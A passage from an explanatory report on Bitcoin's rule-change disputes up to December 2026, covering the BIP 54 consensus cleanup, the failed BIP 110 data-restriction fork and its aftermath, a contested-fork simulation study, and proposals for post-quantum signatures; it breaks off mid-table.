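Sztorc then planned to leave Bitcoin instead of persuading them. He scheduled a hard fork for August 2026 to start a new currency with drivechains in its rules. He called it eCash, a name it shares with the 2020 offshoot of Bitcoin Cash. A fork like this needs nobody's consent, but it gives up Bitcoin's network and needs its own miners and buyers. Bitcoin still had no drivechains that November, and Sztorc was still arguing about its next soft fork.

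Leaving also recreates a problem Ethereum had in 2016, when a payment made on one chain was also valid on the other. Bitcoin Optech describes a prototype by Sjors Provoost that lets a payment refer to an earlier block, which makes the payment valid only on a chain containing that block. Bitcoin would have to adopt this through a soft fork before a split.

### A repair that few people oppose

BIP 54, the "consensus cleanup", adds no features. It would fix four faults that date back to Bitcoin's first release.

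| Fault | What someone could do | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time warp | With most of the hashrate, make blocks arrive far too quickly | Limit how far timestamps can jump backwards between difficulty periods |
| Slow blocks | Mine a block that takes other nodes many minutes to check | Allow at most 2,500 signature operations in a transaction's pre-SegWit scripts |
| 64-byte transactions | Convince a lightweight wallet that a block contains a payment that isn't there | Forbid transactions of exactly 64 bytes, not counting the witness |
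| Duplicate transactions | Repeat certain early subsidy payments, from about 2046 | Make each subsidy payment include a number based on its block's height |

The time warp depends on how nodes adjust the difficulty of mining. Every 2,016 blocks, they compare the timestamps of the first and last blocks in the period, which should be about two weeks apart. Miners write the timestamps, each of which must be later than the median of the previous 11 and at most two hours ahead of a node's clock. The difficulty calculation ignores the interval between the last block of one period and the first block of the next.

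If nearly all miners collude, they can give most blocks the earliest timestamp allowed, which moves forward by only about a second every six blocks, and give the last block of each period the true time. The next block can return to the old time because one late timestamp hardly affects the median of 11 timestamps. Every period therefore appears to have begun when the attack did.

| Period | Real length | Apparent length | Difficulty afterwards |
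|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 14 days | Unchanged |
| 2 | 14 days | 28 days | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7 days | 35 days | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2.8 days | 37.8 days | About 1/14 |
| 5 | 1 day | 38.8 days | About 1/37 |

By day 39 a block arrives every 16 seconds, and miners collect new coins at 37 times the intended rate. In *Consensus Cleanup*, Poinsot and Corallo (2025) describe this as stealing the subsidy from future miners. Their fix prevents miners from dating the first block of a period more than two hours earlier than the previous block. Miners could then lower the difficulty by only about 0.6% per period.

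Miners have little reason to try the attack, since it would wreck the currency they are paid in. Slow blocks are a more practical threat, because a single miner can make one and start on the next block while rivals are still checking it. Bitcoin Optech (2024) put the worst-case checking time at more than three minutes on a modern laptop and 90 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer that many people use to run nodes at home. Bitcoin Core 30.0 added the limit on signature operations to its relay policy (*bip-0054*), but a miner can still put transactions that exceed the limit directly into a block.

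Even these fixes have met objections. The ban on 64-byte transactions is the most disputed, since some such transactions could be useful. Rubin proposed rejecting only blocks in which the confusion actually arises, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026). Fixing the time warp would largely prevent Mark Friedenbach's 2018 proposal to exploit it to fit more transactions into Bitcoin without a hard fork. Antoine Riard replied that the idea was unsound, since old nodes would still have to download all the extra data.

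The repairs have taken years:

- In 2019 Matt Corallo published a first version, which the developers put off. Antoine Poinsot later revived it.
- In April 2025 the new version became BIP 54.
- In February 2026 Poinsot (2026), in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition*, announced that it was running on a test network.
- On 22 May 2026 the editors merged *BIP 54* (2026), which changed its status from Draft to Complete.
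- On 24 July Poinsot offered the code to Bitcoin Core in darosior's *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* (2026).

That same month, Bitcoin Park's *TUESDAY, JUL28* reported that 42.2% of miners were already formatting their subsidy payments to fit BIP 54. The proposal has no signalling mechanism yet, so this was preparation rather than a vote. Riard thought developers might realistically start considering activation in the second half of 2027. Basis Desk reported that developers at TABConf guessed dates from September 2027 to 2028 or later. A nearly uncontested repair will therefore have taken at least eight years, largely because few people worked on it and no attack made it urgent.

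Poinsot and Corallo put the four fixes in one package to avoid repeating the work of deploying a soft fork. This saves three rounds of campaigning, but the dispute over 64-byte transactions can now delay the other three fixes.

In November 2026 Corallo put the chance that BIP 54 would be Bitcoin's next soft fork at 80%. He thought it would give practice to developers who had never been through an upgrade, and leave a procedure that later proposals could reuse. Sztorc called it "janitorial maintenance". Corallo's argument is sound, since even Taproot, which almost everyone wanted, set off a long quarrel about how to activate it. An uncontested repair can help settle that question, but developers won't learn from it how to choose between rival covenant designs.

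### Whether Bitcoin should stop changing

The table below counts permanent soft forks, based mainly on the histories by Bitcoin Optech and BitMEX. Changes activated together count as one, and temporary rules such as BIP 91 don't count.

| Period | Soft forks | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 7 | Time locks, the most-work rule, two script repairs, disabled instructions, the overflow fix, the 1 MB limit |
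| 2011–2014 | 3 | P2SH, BIPs 30 and 34 |
| 2015–2017 | 4 | Strict signatures, two kinds of time lock, SegWit |
| 2018–2021 | 1 | Taproot |
| 2022–early December 2026 | 0 | None |

The five years since Taproot are the longest gap between rule changes so far. Bitcoin changes its rules less often than it used to, but counting the changes can't show whether it changes them too rarely. A quick patch by Nakamoto counts as much as SegWit, and a protocol with fewer serious bugs needs fewer repairs. The count also leaves out work that needs no new consensus rules, such as silent payments, which let someone publish a single address without linking the payments they receive. Bitcoin Park reports that the cryptographic code for silent payments took two and a half years, five attempts and 1,284 review comments to get into the library that Bitcoin Core uses. Miners and exchanges had no veto over that code,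 so some of Bitcoin's slowness comes from careful review.

If the trend continues, Bitcoin will ossify, meaning its rules will become impossible to change in practice. Some holders would welcome this, because people who save for decades want to know that the rules will be the same when they spend. Stacked Bitcoin's *The first real soft fork fight since Taproot* argues that a proposal taking six years to reach the starting line is a result of Bitcoin's design and not a sign of dysfunction.

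Another argument is that every change can introduce bugs. In 2018 developers found that an earlier attempt to speed up block checking would have let a miner create coins by spending the same output twice. That bug came from a change to the software rather than the rules, and Bitcoin Core would keep changing even if the rules were frozen, so Taproot is a better example. It removed some limits on scripts, which made it easier to store images in blocks, and the resulting dispute led to the BIP 110 fork of 2026.

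Ossification might also protect Bitcoin from capture. Yee warned in *The Coming Battle Over Bitcoin Governance* (2021) that companies, investors and regulators would gain influence over Bitcoin's rules as it became part of ordinary finance. Nobody can be pressured into changing rules that are frozen. But a freeze also helps anyone who benefits from an existing fault, and it doesn't stop regulators from acting through exchanges.

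One argument against ossification is that Bitcoin still has faults like those BIP 54 would fix. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Consensus Cleanup* argues that these could threaten Bitcoin's long-term prospects if developers don't address them properly. A permanent freeze is also impossible because blocks store the time as a 32-bit number, which will run out in 2106. Nodes will then reject every new block unless there has been a hard fork. Replacing the signature scheme may be far more urgent than fixing the time limit.

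Developers' experience is also a concern, because someone who began working on Bitcoin Core in 2022 has never taken part in activating a soft fork. In *Transitory soft forks for consensus cleanup forks* (2024), Harding calls the process an "obstacle-course marathon" and doubts that developers would want to go through it for a change that would later expire. If experienced developers leave before the next soft fork, people who have never activated one might have to make an urgent repair.

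People may also turn to intermediaries for features that Bitcoin lacks. A post in *Transitory Soft Forks for Consensus Cleanup Forks* points out that a trusted third party can imitate almost any proposed feature by signing only the transactions the feature would allow. Ana could have her vault today if a company agreed to co-sign withdrawals only after a week's delay. By November 2026, Luke Carriere had drafted a common standard for such services, which requires at least one way to spend the money without the co-signer. The co-signer can't take Ana's money alone, so this is safer than leaving it with an exchange. But she has to trust the company to enforce the delay, and hackers or a court could make it break its promise.

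Nobody has measured how much activity Bitcoin's lack of covenants has driven to intermediaries. Many people leave their coins with an exchange or buy shares in a bitcoin fund because they don't want to look after keys at all, and CTV would do little to change that.

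## The dispute over stored data and the failed BIP-110 fork, 2023 to 2026

While some developers were trying to add covenants, other people in Bitcoin wanted to restrict what could be stored in blocks. Since early 2023, users had been filling blocks with pictures, tokens and text, and many node owners thought the ledger should carry only payments. In August 2026 thousands of nodes began enforcing BIP 110, a soft fork to limit such data. Almost no miners joined them, and their chain stalled after two blocks.

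### Three ways to store a picture

Suppose Ana wants to put a picture of 64,000 bytes in the ledger.

The oldest method uses fake addresses. A typical Taproot output contains a 32-byte public key, and nodes don't check that anyone holds the matching secret key. Ana cuts the picture into 2,000 pieces and sends a tiny sum to each as if it were a public key, so nobody can ever spend those coins.

She could instead use an OP_RETURN output, which starts with an instruction that makes it unspendable and can be followed by any data. Bitcoin Core began relaying small versions of these outputs in 2014, mainly to draw people away from fake addresses.

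Inscriptions are the newest method. The programmer Casey Rodarmor launched them in January 2023 as part of Ordinals, a scheme for numbering and trading individual satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin). Ana puts the picture inside a Taproot script, after a condition that is always false, so nodes skip it when they run the script. One transaction locks some coins to the script, and a second spends them, which reveals the picture. The picture is stored in the witness, where SegWit counts each byte as one unit of weight instead of four.

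| Method | Weight per byte of data | Fee for Ana's picture | What every node must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake addresses | 5.4 | About $103, plus $396 in coins that nobody can spend | 2,000 unspent outputs |
| OP_RETURN | 4 | About $77 | Nothing |
| Inscription | 1 | About $19, plus a small extra transaction | One ordinary unspent output |

These fees assume half a satoshi per unit of weight, roughly the average in November 2026, and a price of $60,000 per bitcoin. The $396 arises because Bitcoin Core by default won't relay a transaction with a Taproot output worth less than 330 satoshis.

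The last column matters most to node owners. An owner short of disk space can set a node to delete old blocks after checking them, which also removes any pictures in OP_RETURN outputs or inscriptions. But the node has to keep the list of unspent outputs because it checks every new payment against it, and the list works best in fast, expensive memory. OP_RETURN outputs never go on the list, while outputs to fake addresses stay on it forever because a node can't prove that nobody has the key.

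BRC-20 tokens, which appeared in March 2023, have also lengthened the list of unspent outputs. They record each transfer in a short text inscription and usually leave a tiny output behind. The number of unspent outputs roughly doubled over the next two years. The outputs left by these tokens are spendable, but many hold so little that spending them is hardly worth the fee.

### Whether stored data overuses the commons

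*BIP 110* (Dathon Ohm, 2025) makes an argument close to Hardin's. Someone who stores a picture pays the same kind of one-off fee as someone who sends a payment, but gets indefinite storage from every node instead of a single service from a miner.

Payments place the same burden on nodes, which have to store and serve them too. Ohm answers that node owners are happy to do this for payments because Bitcoin couldn't function as money otherwise. It is reasonable to distinguish users who contribute to a shared purpose from those who don't, but this distinction depends on what the data is for and not on the burden it creates, since a byte of an image takes no more disk space than a byte of a signature.

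The rules already cap the size of blocks, so in a full block Ana's picture takes the place of other transactions. As an inscription, it uses 64,000 units of weight, enough for about 73 payments of 400 bytes each. Those payments would have added 29,000 bytes to the ledger, 35,000 fewer than the picture adds. If she uses OP_RETURN, the picture takes the place of about 291 payments, which would have added 116,000 bytes, so the ledger grows by less than it would have with payments alone.

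When blocks are full, most of the burden falls on people whose payments no longer fit. The average fee passed $100 on the day of the April 2024 halving, when another kind of token, Runes, launched. Ohm argues that high fees push people towards payment companies, which can refuse to serve them. That is a real loss, but these people were outbid for space, and a rush of ordinary payments would have had the same effect. The high fees also paid for mining, although this income had mostly faded by 2026.

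When a block has room to spare, the picture adds to the total data in it. At an estimated 4 cents in network traffic per 500-byte payment, Ana's 64,000 bytes would cost all the nodes together about $5. She pays $19 for the inscription, which is more than that cost, but none of the money goes to the people who bear it.

The commons argument is therefore weak for OP_RETURN, somewhat stronger for inscriptions and strongest for fake addresses. The block limit restricts how fast people can add unspent outputs but not how many can accumulate. The arithmetic also leaves out legal risk. Some pictures are illegal to possess, and a node owner who fears prosecution may not care that storing one costs a fraction of a cent.

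### Why the filters leaked

For years, Bitcoin Core nodes by default did not relay transactions with OP_RETURN outputs longer than 83 bytes. The limit applied only to relay, so a miner could still include a longer output in a block.

Such a norm works only if nearly everyone follows it. Each node typically opens eight connections for relaying transactions and receives about eight more from other nodes. If 90% of nodes refuse to relay a transaction, each of the remaining 10% still has an average of 1.6 neighbours that will relay it. In a random network, an average above one is enough to join many of these nodes into a single connected group, so about 94% of all nodes would have to run the filter to break that group up.

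A filter on every node can't stop people from sending transactions straight to miners. On 1 February 2023 the pool Luxor mined an inscription of almost 4 MB, about ten times the size that default nodes would relay. A year later the mining company MARA opened a service, Slipstream, for submitting unusual transactions directly. If only one pool with 5% of the hashrate accepts a transaction, the transaction will get into a block in a little over three hours on average.

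A mining pool that accepts data keeps the whole fee, while any benefit of refusing is shared by everyone, so miners have a reason to break the norm of refusing data. Node owners can't deter them with the kind of small penalties that Ostrom found in successful commons.

Private submission also favours large pools, which can attract such business more easily than small ones. And when a block contains transactions that other nodes have not seen, those nodes must fetch the transactions before they can check the block, which slows its spread across the network.

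The filters had some effect, since very few OP_RETURN outputs exceeded the limit before 2025. But price may have mattered as much, because an inscription is cheaper than an OP_RETURN output for anything longer than about 140 bytes.

### Bitcoin Core 30 and the rise of Knots

The dispute over the limit came to a head in 2025 over a plan by Citrea, a company building a payment system on top of Bitcoin. Citrea needed to store 144 bytes in the outputs of certain transactions. An OP_RETURN output within the limit could hold 80, so Citrea planned to put the other 64 in two fake addresses. Several Core developers concluded that the limit was now encouraging people to store data in fake addresses, which it was supposed to prevent.

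Bitcoin Core 30, released in October 2025, raised the default limit to 100,000 bytes. According to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026), supporters said the change brought the defaults into line with what miners already accepted. Opponents said it encouraged spam and made it easier to store illegal material.

Opponents could refuse to upgrade, or change the setting back. Many switched to Bitcoin Knots, Luke Dashjr's modified version of Bitcoin Core, which has stricter filters by default. Knots ran on about 2% of publicly reachable nodes in January 2025 and about 20% when Bitcoin Core version 30 came out. This was the largest move away from Bitcoin Core since the block size dispute. However, one person can run dozens of nodes, so these percentages don't show how many people switched.

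The switch to Knots did little to keep data out of blocks. Only a fifth of nodes ran Knots, far below the 94% needed for its filter to work, and miners could ignore the filter anyway.

### From relay policy to a consensus rule

Two weeks after the release, Ohm, posting as dathonohm (2025), published *BIP 110*, a draft soft fork first called BIP 444. It would temporarily make the size limits consensus rules, so that nodes would reject any block that broke them.

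The first draft relied heavily on legal risk. dathonohm argued that when Bitcoin Core's default limit was 83 bytes, a node owner could say that somebody had abused the system, whereas a 100,000-byte default made data storage look like an intended use, so a court might hold node owners responsible for what they stored. Jameson Lopp, a developer and prominent critic, replied that Bitcoin has no authority that could officially approve anything, and that nodes had always faced this risk. Another reviewer pointed out that the ledger already contained illegal images, and that even 80 bytes of text can break the law in some countries. A participant asked for a lawyer's opinion supporting the claim, but nobody produced one in the exchange that followed.

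A more awkward objection for supporters of Knots was that they had spent a year arguing that filters worked and were now proposing a consensus rule because filters had failed. Ohm later answered that policy was still the best place to fight spam but could never stop a miner who wanted to include it.

The final version had seven rules, which fall into five groups.

| Limit | What it was aimed at | What it left open or put at risk |
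|---|---|---|
| At most 34 bytes for a new output's script, or 83 if it is an OP_RETURN | Large OP_RETURN outputs | Fake addresses, which need only 34 bytes |
| At most 256 bytes for each piece of data in a script or its inputs | Whole files in one piece | The same files cut into smaller pieces |
| No OP_IF or OP_NOTIF (conditional instructions) when a Taproot script runs | The usual wrapper for inscriptions | Some wallets that use these instructions for ordinary conditions |
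| At most 128 branches in a Taproot tree | Data disguised as a long list of hashes | BitVM, a technique that needs very large trees |
| No use of the parts of Taproot and SegWit reserved for future upgrades | Fields with no size limit | Other soft forks, which would have to wait |

The rules would have lasted 52,416 blocks, about a year. Ohm said they were temporary because they were blunt and would block the places where developers normally attach new features. Coins that existed before activation were exempt, so that nobody's savings would freeze. Ohm conceded that a few people could still lose money, for example if they had pre-signed Taproot transactions that relied on a forbidden script.

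Ohm chose 256 bytes because modern compression can reduce an image to 300 or 400 bytes, and expected the limit to make storing data more demanding "both in fees and in effort". Fees would have risen very little. Ana could have cut her picture into 250 pieces of 256 bytes and followed each with an instruction to discard it, without using OP_IF. This would have added about 1% to the size of her inscription. BRC-20 messages are already shorter than 256 bytes, so those tokens would have needed only a new wrapper.

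The first limit could have made matters worse. Anyone who insisted on putting data in outputs would have had to choose between 83 bytes of OP_RETURN and fake addresses, the same choice Citrea faced in 2025. Early in 2026 a developer stored an image without using OP_RETURN, Taproot or OP_IF, to show how easily people could get around the restrictions.

Ohm accepted that no rule could eliminate stored data. The rule was meant partly to state that Bitcoin did not support it, and to force people to disguise files as something else. Whether making a statement justified changing the consensus rules depends on how seriously one takes the legal danger. The rule had some value if a prosecutor or judge would treat a picture in 256-byte pieces differently from the same picture in one piece, but supporters never established that they would.

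### Signalling with a deadline

An early draft of Ohm's activation plan set a deadline of 1 February 2026 and included an emergency method for reacting to a block with illegal content. In November 2025 Ohm dropped the emergency method, and later that month moved the deadline to about 1 September.

Miners could lock the rules in early if 1,109 of 2,016 blocks, or 55%, signalled support. Ohm argued that this low threshold was justified because the matter was urgent and the rules would expire. But a soft fork backed by 55% of miners is risky while it is in force, because the other 45% could produce long runs of blocks that ordinary nodes would accept and later abandon, along with any payments in them.

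If signalling fell short, nodes running BIP 110 would reject any block from 961,632 onwards that didn't signal. This followed the model of BIP 148, the 2017 ultimatum. The rules would lock in after 2,016 blocks of compulsory signalling and take effect after another 2,016.

Miners had much less reason to comply than in 2017. Bitcoin Core's developers had backed SegWit, and pools with most of the hashrate had promised to activate it before the deadline. BIP 110 had no such agreement, and it would have stopped miners from accepting some transactions that paid well. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, publicly opposed it in July 2026. He argued that consensus rules should address proven security threats and stay neutral about what a transaction is for. In *A Layman's Guide to BIP-110*, Lopp called the plan reckless and predicted it would fail.

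### Two blocks

In the last two weeks before the deadline, 51 of 2,016 blocks signalled for BIP 110, or 2.53%.

On 8 August 2026, the pool AntPool mined block 961,632 without the BIP 110 signal. Most of the network accepted the block, but nodes running BIP 110 rejected it and waited until a miner called Roughnecks, working through the pool Ocean, mined an alternative. By 6 p.m. New York time, the main chain had reached block 961,640 and the BIP 110 chain was seven blocks behind. Bitcoin's price barely moved from about $65,000, according to The Block.

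The smaller chain inherited a mining difficulty set for the whole network. If every miner who had signalled had stayed with it, it would have produced a block about every six and a half hours. At that rate, the compulsory signalling period, normally two weeks, would have taken 18 months. The difficulty could then have fallen by at most three quarters, so the restrictions planned for September 2026 would not have begun until mid-2028.

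The miners didn't stay with the BIP 110 chain. Signalling had cost them nothing, but mining the smaller chain meant giving up a chance at 3.125 bitcoins, then worth about $203,000, for coins that might never have a buyer. By the next day the main chain had added 134 blocks and the BIP 110 chain still had two. Murch (2026), in *BIP 110*, told the developers' mailing list that the one miner who had produced those two blocks had announced that they were stopping.

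People who ran ordinary nodes did not need to do anything. Their nodes would have switched chains only if the BIP 110 chain had more work behind it. But anyone relying on a BIP 110 node could no longer see new payments on the main chain. Payments could also be valid on both chains. In *BIP 110 (2026)*, a request to change the proposal's official status, the commenter avra911 complained that nobody had properly documented this danger before the split.

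### Closing the file

On 9 August, the BIP editor Jon Atack proposed marking BIP 110 as Closed, the status for proposals no longer in use (Atack, 2026, *BIP 110*). Under BIP 3, anyone may make this change if they announce it and nobody objects within four weeks.

Greg Tonoski objected half an hour later. He said the soft fork had activated, that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing it, and that he was still accepting payments on its chain while he waited for the difficulty to fall. He gave no source for the node count. Anthony Towns replied that the wait would be about 150 years at fewer than one block every four weeks. He suggested closing the proposal once 18 to 28 days had passed without a new block. Tonoski asked why four weeks should be the test, and whether people with coins on the smaller chain were supposed to lose them.

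Murch answered that the smaller chain was now a separate currency, a "forkcoin", which the BIP repository doesn't cover. The editors had to judge whether anybody had raised a genuine objection. BIP 3 gave them a procedure for this, but the result didn't change which rules any node enforced.

They had no written procedure for removing an editor. In *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors*, also on 9 August, Murch proposed removing Dashjr because of his part in the fork and in earlier disputes. Dashjr had edited BIPs for years, at times alone. He lost his access about 26 hours after the motion, according to The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*. He called the accusations false. He had just announced a sabbatical from Ocean, where he was chief technology officer.

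The editors could reasonably doubt that someone leading a breakaway currency should help manage Bitcoin's proposals. But they removed the member in about a day, with no guidance from their filing rules, which had taken them over a month to agree on. The people who control the repository can remove access on their own, whereas changing Bitcoin's rules requires the whole network.

### A new chain after all

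BIP 110's remaining supporters turned to a hard fork. Dashjr's *Draft BIP* specified replacing Bitcoin's hash function with BLAKE2b, so that existing mining machines would be useless on the new chain. Miners who had left could then neither rescue nor attack it. The new rules began at block 961,640, which had to contain a newspaper headline from 30 August. The BIP 110 chain had added only eight blocks in the three weeks since the split, while the main chain had added about 3,000.

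The first block under the new rules was about four million times easier to find than the last one under the old rules. Everyone on the chain had to install new software, so Dashjr also redesigned the block header, the short summary that miners hash. He added a count of the block's transactions, which addresses the weakness in lightweight wallets that BIP 54 would fix by banning 64-byte transactions. Bitcoin's developers had been working on that fix since 2019. Dashjr's group was small enough to agree on everything and made its version in three weeks, but only the few people who had followed the group onto the new chain benefit from it.

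### Who left whom

Dashjr, however, says that BIP 110's signalling requirement was part of Bitcoin's rules from block 961,632, so the blocks that most miners then produced were invalid. He says those miners had attempted a "hostile hard fork" and created a currency that he calls Spamcoin, while the real Bitcoin nearly stalled.

There is a serious principle behind this. Bitcoin Well's *What BIP-110 Actually Proved* quotes a developer connected with Ocean who said that proof of work is pointless if the people doing it also decide what is valid. Full nodes do exist to reject invalid blocks, however many miners support them. But the miners' blocks were valid under the rules that most nodes had run for years, and the owners of those nodes had declined to install new ones, so the miners did not decide this alone. Dashjr's account holds only if a rule becomes part of Bitcoin once its supporters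 enforce it, whether or not others agree.

Bitcoin Well, a company that sells bitcoin, also argues that once nodes reject blocks that don't signal, signalling becomes a demand and no longer measures miners' readiness. BIP 110 requested miners' support and then penalised those who didn't signal. BIP 148, which many of BIP 110's critics remember as a victory for users, did the same in 2017. The main difference is that miners complied in 2017.

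People who value resistance to change saw the fork's failure as a success, because a determined minority had tried to restrict what others could do with their coins and nearly everyone else could safely ignore it. Others, who think Bitcoin's shared resources need better protection, saw it as a warning that node owners have no effective way to limit the burden they bear. Both views are fair, though the second would be stronger if BIP 110 had done more to reduce that burden.

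### Simulating a contested fork

A month before the split, Peter Foytik and colleagues tried to measure who decides such contests in *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*. They ran real Bitcoin Core nodes on a private network and divided them between a chain with new, stricter rules and one with the old rules. The full network had eight mining pools, 24 economic nodes such as exchanges, and 28 user nodes.

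The nodes checked and passed on real blocks, but formulas simulated the decisions of the people running them. Each pool preferred one of the two chains or had no preference, and a committed pool kept to its choice until its losses passed a limit. Economic nodes followed similar rules. Their weight was based 70% on the coins they held and 30% on the volume they handled. By this measure, economic nodes had 96.5% of all the weight, and four large exchanges had about two-thirds.

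Foytik and colleagues report 1,330 valid runs. Their totals are slightly off, since they started 1,374 and excluded 24, but the difference is too small to matter much. They found these thresholds:

- If less than about 45–50% of economic weight backed the new rules, the old chain won, whatever the pools did.
- If more than about 78–82% backed them, the new chain always won.
- In between, the result depended on which pools were committed to each side and how much they were willing to lose.

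In one extreme run, the new rules began with 90% of the hashrate but only 7% of economic weight, and lost. The number and behaviour of user nodes did not affect the result of any of the 36 runs that tested them.

These results depend heavily on how the model sets prices. Once a split lasts, the price of a chain's coins is

base price × (0.3 × chain + 0.5 × economic weight + 0.2 × hashrate),

where each factor compares the chain with its rival. Suppose the new chain has 70% of the economic weight but only 30% on each of the other two measures. Its score is 0.09 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.5, exactly level with its rival. Pools then follow the price. The formula therefore builds in much of the conclusion that economic weight matters more than hashrate. The finding about users is also close to an assumption, since the model gives all economic nodes together 2,197 times the users' weight.

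The study's results also complicate its main conclusion. The researchers tested difficulty adjustments every 144 blocks and every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin's actual interval. They then measured how much each factor helped predict the winner.

| Factor | Adjustment every 144 blocks | Adjustment every 2,016 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of economic weight behind the new rules | 77.2% | 20.2% |
| Share of committed pools behind the new rules | 11.3% | 52.8% |
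| How large a loss pools would accept | 5.5% | 17.1% |
| How strongly pools held their preference | 6.0% | 9.9% |

With the real difficulty-adjustment interval, the pools' commitment predicted the winner better than economic support did. A smaller chain has to survive until its difficulty falls, so it needs miners who will accept losses in the meantime. Foytik and colleagues put that wait at about 14 days, but it is longer for a minority chain, and one with a quarter of the hashrate would need eight weeks.

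They also report that when 60–70% of economic weight supports the new rules, winning over the largest pool can paradoxically make the new chain lose, because the pools left on the other side are the most stubborn. This is doubtful, because the results they present as confirmation seem to show the opposite, that more commitment helps the new chain. In a random sample of 64 runs with the real interval, the old chain won all 12 runs in which the new rules had 24.6% or less of the committed pools, and the new chain won all 52 in which they had 26% or more.

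The model also caps each chain's price movement at 20%, so it can't produce a gap as wide as the one between SegWit2x coins and ordinary bitcoins in 2017. By the model's measure of economic weight, SegWit2x should have been a strong contender because so many large exchanges backed it, but their customers didn't want its coins. SegWit2x was a hard fork and the model covers soft forks, but traders set the price in both cases. By crediting customers' coins to the exchange that holds them, the model leaves out customers' choice of which coins to hold, which is how users have had the most influence.

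BIP 110 is a weak test of whether miners, exchanges or holders decide Bitcoin's rules. It had 2.53% of blocks and little visible support from exchanges, so it would have failed in any of those cases. Its failure does count against the idea that running enough nodes can change the rules. If Tonoski's estimate was right, 18,000 nodes enforced BIP 110, and they couldn't get a third block within a day.

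## Replacing the signature scheme, 2025 to December 2026

If Bitcoin's signatures failed, anyone who could forge them could spend other people's money. That would be much worse than the outcome for the opponents of stored data, who lost their campaign but kept their coins. To prevent such theft, Bitcoin's users would have to add a new signature scheme, move their coins to it, and decide what to do about coins that never move. They agree most about adding a scheme and least about what to do with the unmoved coins.

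### What the signatures protect

A secret key in Bitcoin is a very large random number, k. The matching public key is P = k × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve called secp256k1, and multiplying means adding k copies of G together under the curve's rules. A home computer can calculate P from k in microseconds. Finding k from P takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 operations by the best publicly known method. *Bitcoin and Quantum Computing* (Milton and Shikhelman, 2025), a report from the research organisation Chaincode, estimates that this would take the fastest supercomputer of 2024 more than 100 quadrillion years.

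A large enough quantum computer could find k in hours or days using Shor's algorithm. A thief could then sign exactly as the owner would, and no node could distinguish the two signatures. Google's Willow processor, announced in December 2024, had 105 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Milton and Shikhelman put the minimum for a commercially useful machine at about 1,000 error-corrected qubits, each of which needs 10 to 1,000 physical ones. In a 2024 survey they cite, 10 of 32 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at roughly 50% or higher.

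A mathematical discovery could do the same damage on ordinary computers, and perhaps with less warning, because nobody would have to build a new kind of machine first. Heilman raised this possibility in *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin to maintain security* (February 2026) and was particularly concerned about "an unexpected breakthrough in Mathematics driven by AI approaches".

Mining is in less danger because it depends on hash functions, which Shor's algorithm doesn't break. Quantum computers could speed up the guessing that mining involves, but Milton and Shikhelman doubt that these computers could compete with specialised mining machines in the foreseeable future.

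### Which coins are exposed

A thief needs the public key to work out the private key. Many of the earliest outputs contain the public key itself, and Milton and Shikhelman count about 1.72 million bitcoins in these outputs, many of them mined in Nakamoto's time and never moved. Taproot outputs also contain a public key.

Most other addresses show only a hash of the key, and the owner reveals the key when spending. If Ana receives more coins at an address she has already spent from, those coins are exposed too. Exchanges often reuse addresses this way. In all, Milton and Shikhelman estimate that about 6.26 million bitcoins, nearly a third of the supply, are exposed. At $47,000 each, roughly the price on 8 December 2026, they would be worth about $294 billion.

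A hash protects coins only until they are spent. When Ana spends hers, she reveals her public key, usually minutes before a miner puts the payment into a block. A thief who could work out her secret key in that time could send a rival payment with a higher fee. The first quantum computers able to break keys would probably be too slow for this, so coins whose public keys are already visible would be in danger first.

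### What larger signatures would do to blocks

The main proposals rely on hash functions, which Bitcoin already uses. To sign a single bit, Ben picks two secret numbers and publishes the hash of each. He later reveals the first number for a 0 or the second for a 1, and anyone can check it against the published hash. Signing a 256-bit message this way means revealing 256 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total. Ben can use each set of numbers only once, because a second signature would reveal more of his secrets and help a thief forge a third.

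Modern designs produce smaller signatures and use a Merkle tree to collect many one-time keys under a single public key. SLH-DSA, a US standard, has signatures of about 8 KB and doesn't require a wallet to track which one-time keys it has used. Jonas Nick and Mikhail Kudinov introduced SHRINCS in December 2025, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). Its signatures are much smaller than SLH-DSA's as long as the wallet keeps a count of the keys it has used. If the wallet loses that count, for example because its owner restored it from an old backup, it switches to larger signatures that don't need one. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Researchers Draft SHRINCS Post-Quantum Scheme* (2026) puts the smallest SHRINCS signatures at 548 bytes.

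A Taproot payment with one input and two outputs weighs about 616 units, including 64 for the signature. The table shows what happens if only the signature changes.

| Signature | Size in bytes | Payments per block | Payments per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, used by Taproot | 64 | 6,490 | 10.8 |
| SHRINCS at its smallest | 548 | 3,640 | 6.1 |
| A reduced form of SLH-DSA | About 3,000 | 1,130 | 1.9 |
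| Standard SLH-DSA | About 8,000 | 470 | 0.8 |

Real payments would also need room for longer scripts and branch hashes, so the true capacity would be somewhat lower. SHRINCS would cut capacity by about 44% and standard SLH-DSA by 93%. *OP_CHECKSHRINCS*, a post from Blockstream, where Nick works, lists such a "throughput collapse" among the ways an upgrade could fail, along with signature checks too slow for home nodes and signing too slow for hardware wallets.

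Bitcoin could make room for the new signatures by discounting them, as SegWit did for witness data. But nodes would then have to store more data, and people might find ways to put pictures in the discounted space. For this reason, Heilman's plan includes no new discount.

### A new kind of output

BIP 360 would create an output that works like Taproot without the public key. The output contains only m, the hash at the top of the tree of spending conditions. Ana could put an ordinary Schnorr key in one branch and an SLH-DSA key in another. She would normally use the Schnorr branch, which would add 32 bytes to prove that it belongs to the tree. If somebody broke elliptic curve cryptography before she spent her coins, they would see only a hash, and she could use the SLH-DSA branch. This protects her only if she hasn't revealed the Schnorr key by reusing it.

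BIP 360 doesn't include a new signature scheme, so it would also need a new instruction for checking signatures made with one. Developers have considered two other places to put that instruction.

| Design | While elliptic curves are safe | What must happen before a break |
|---|---|---|
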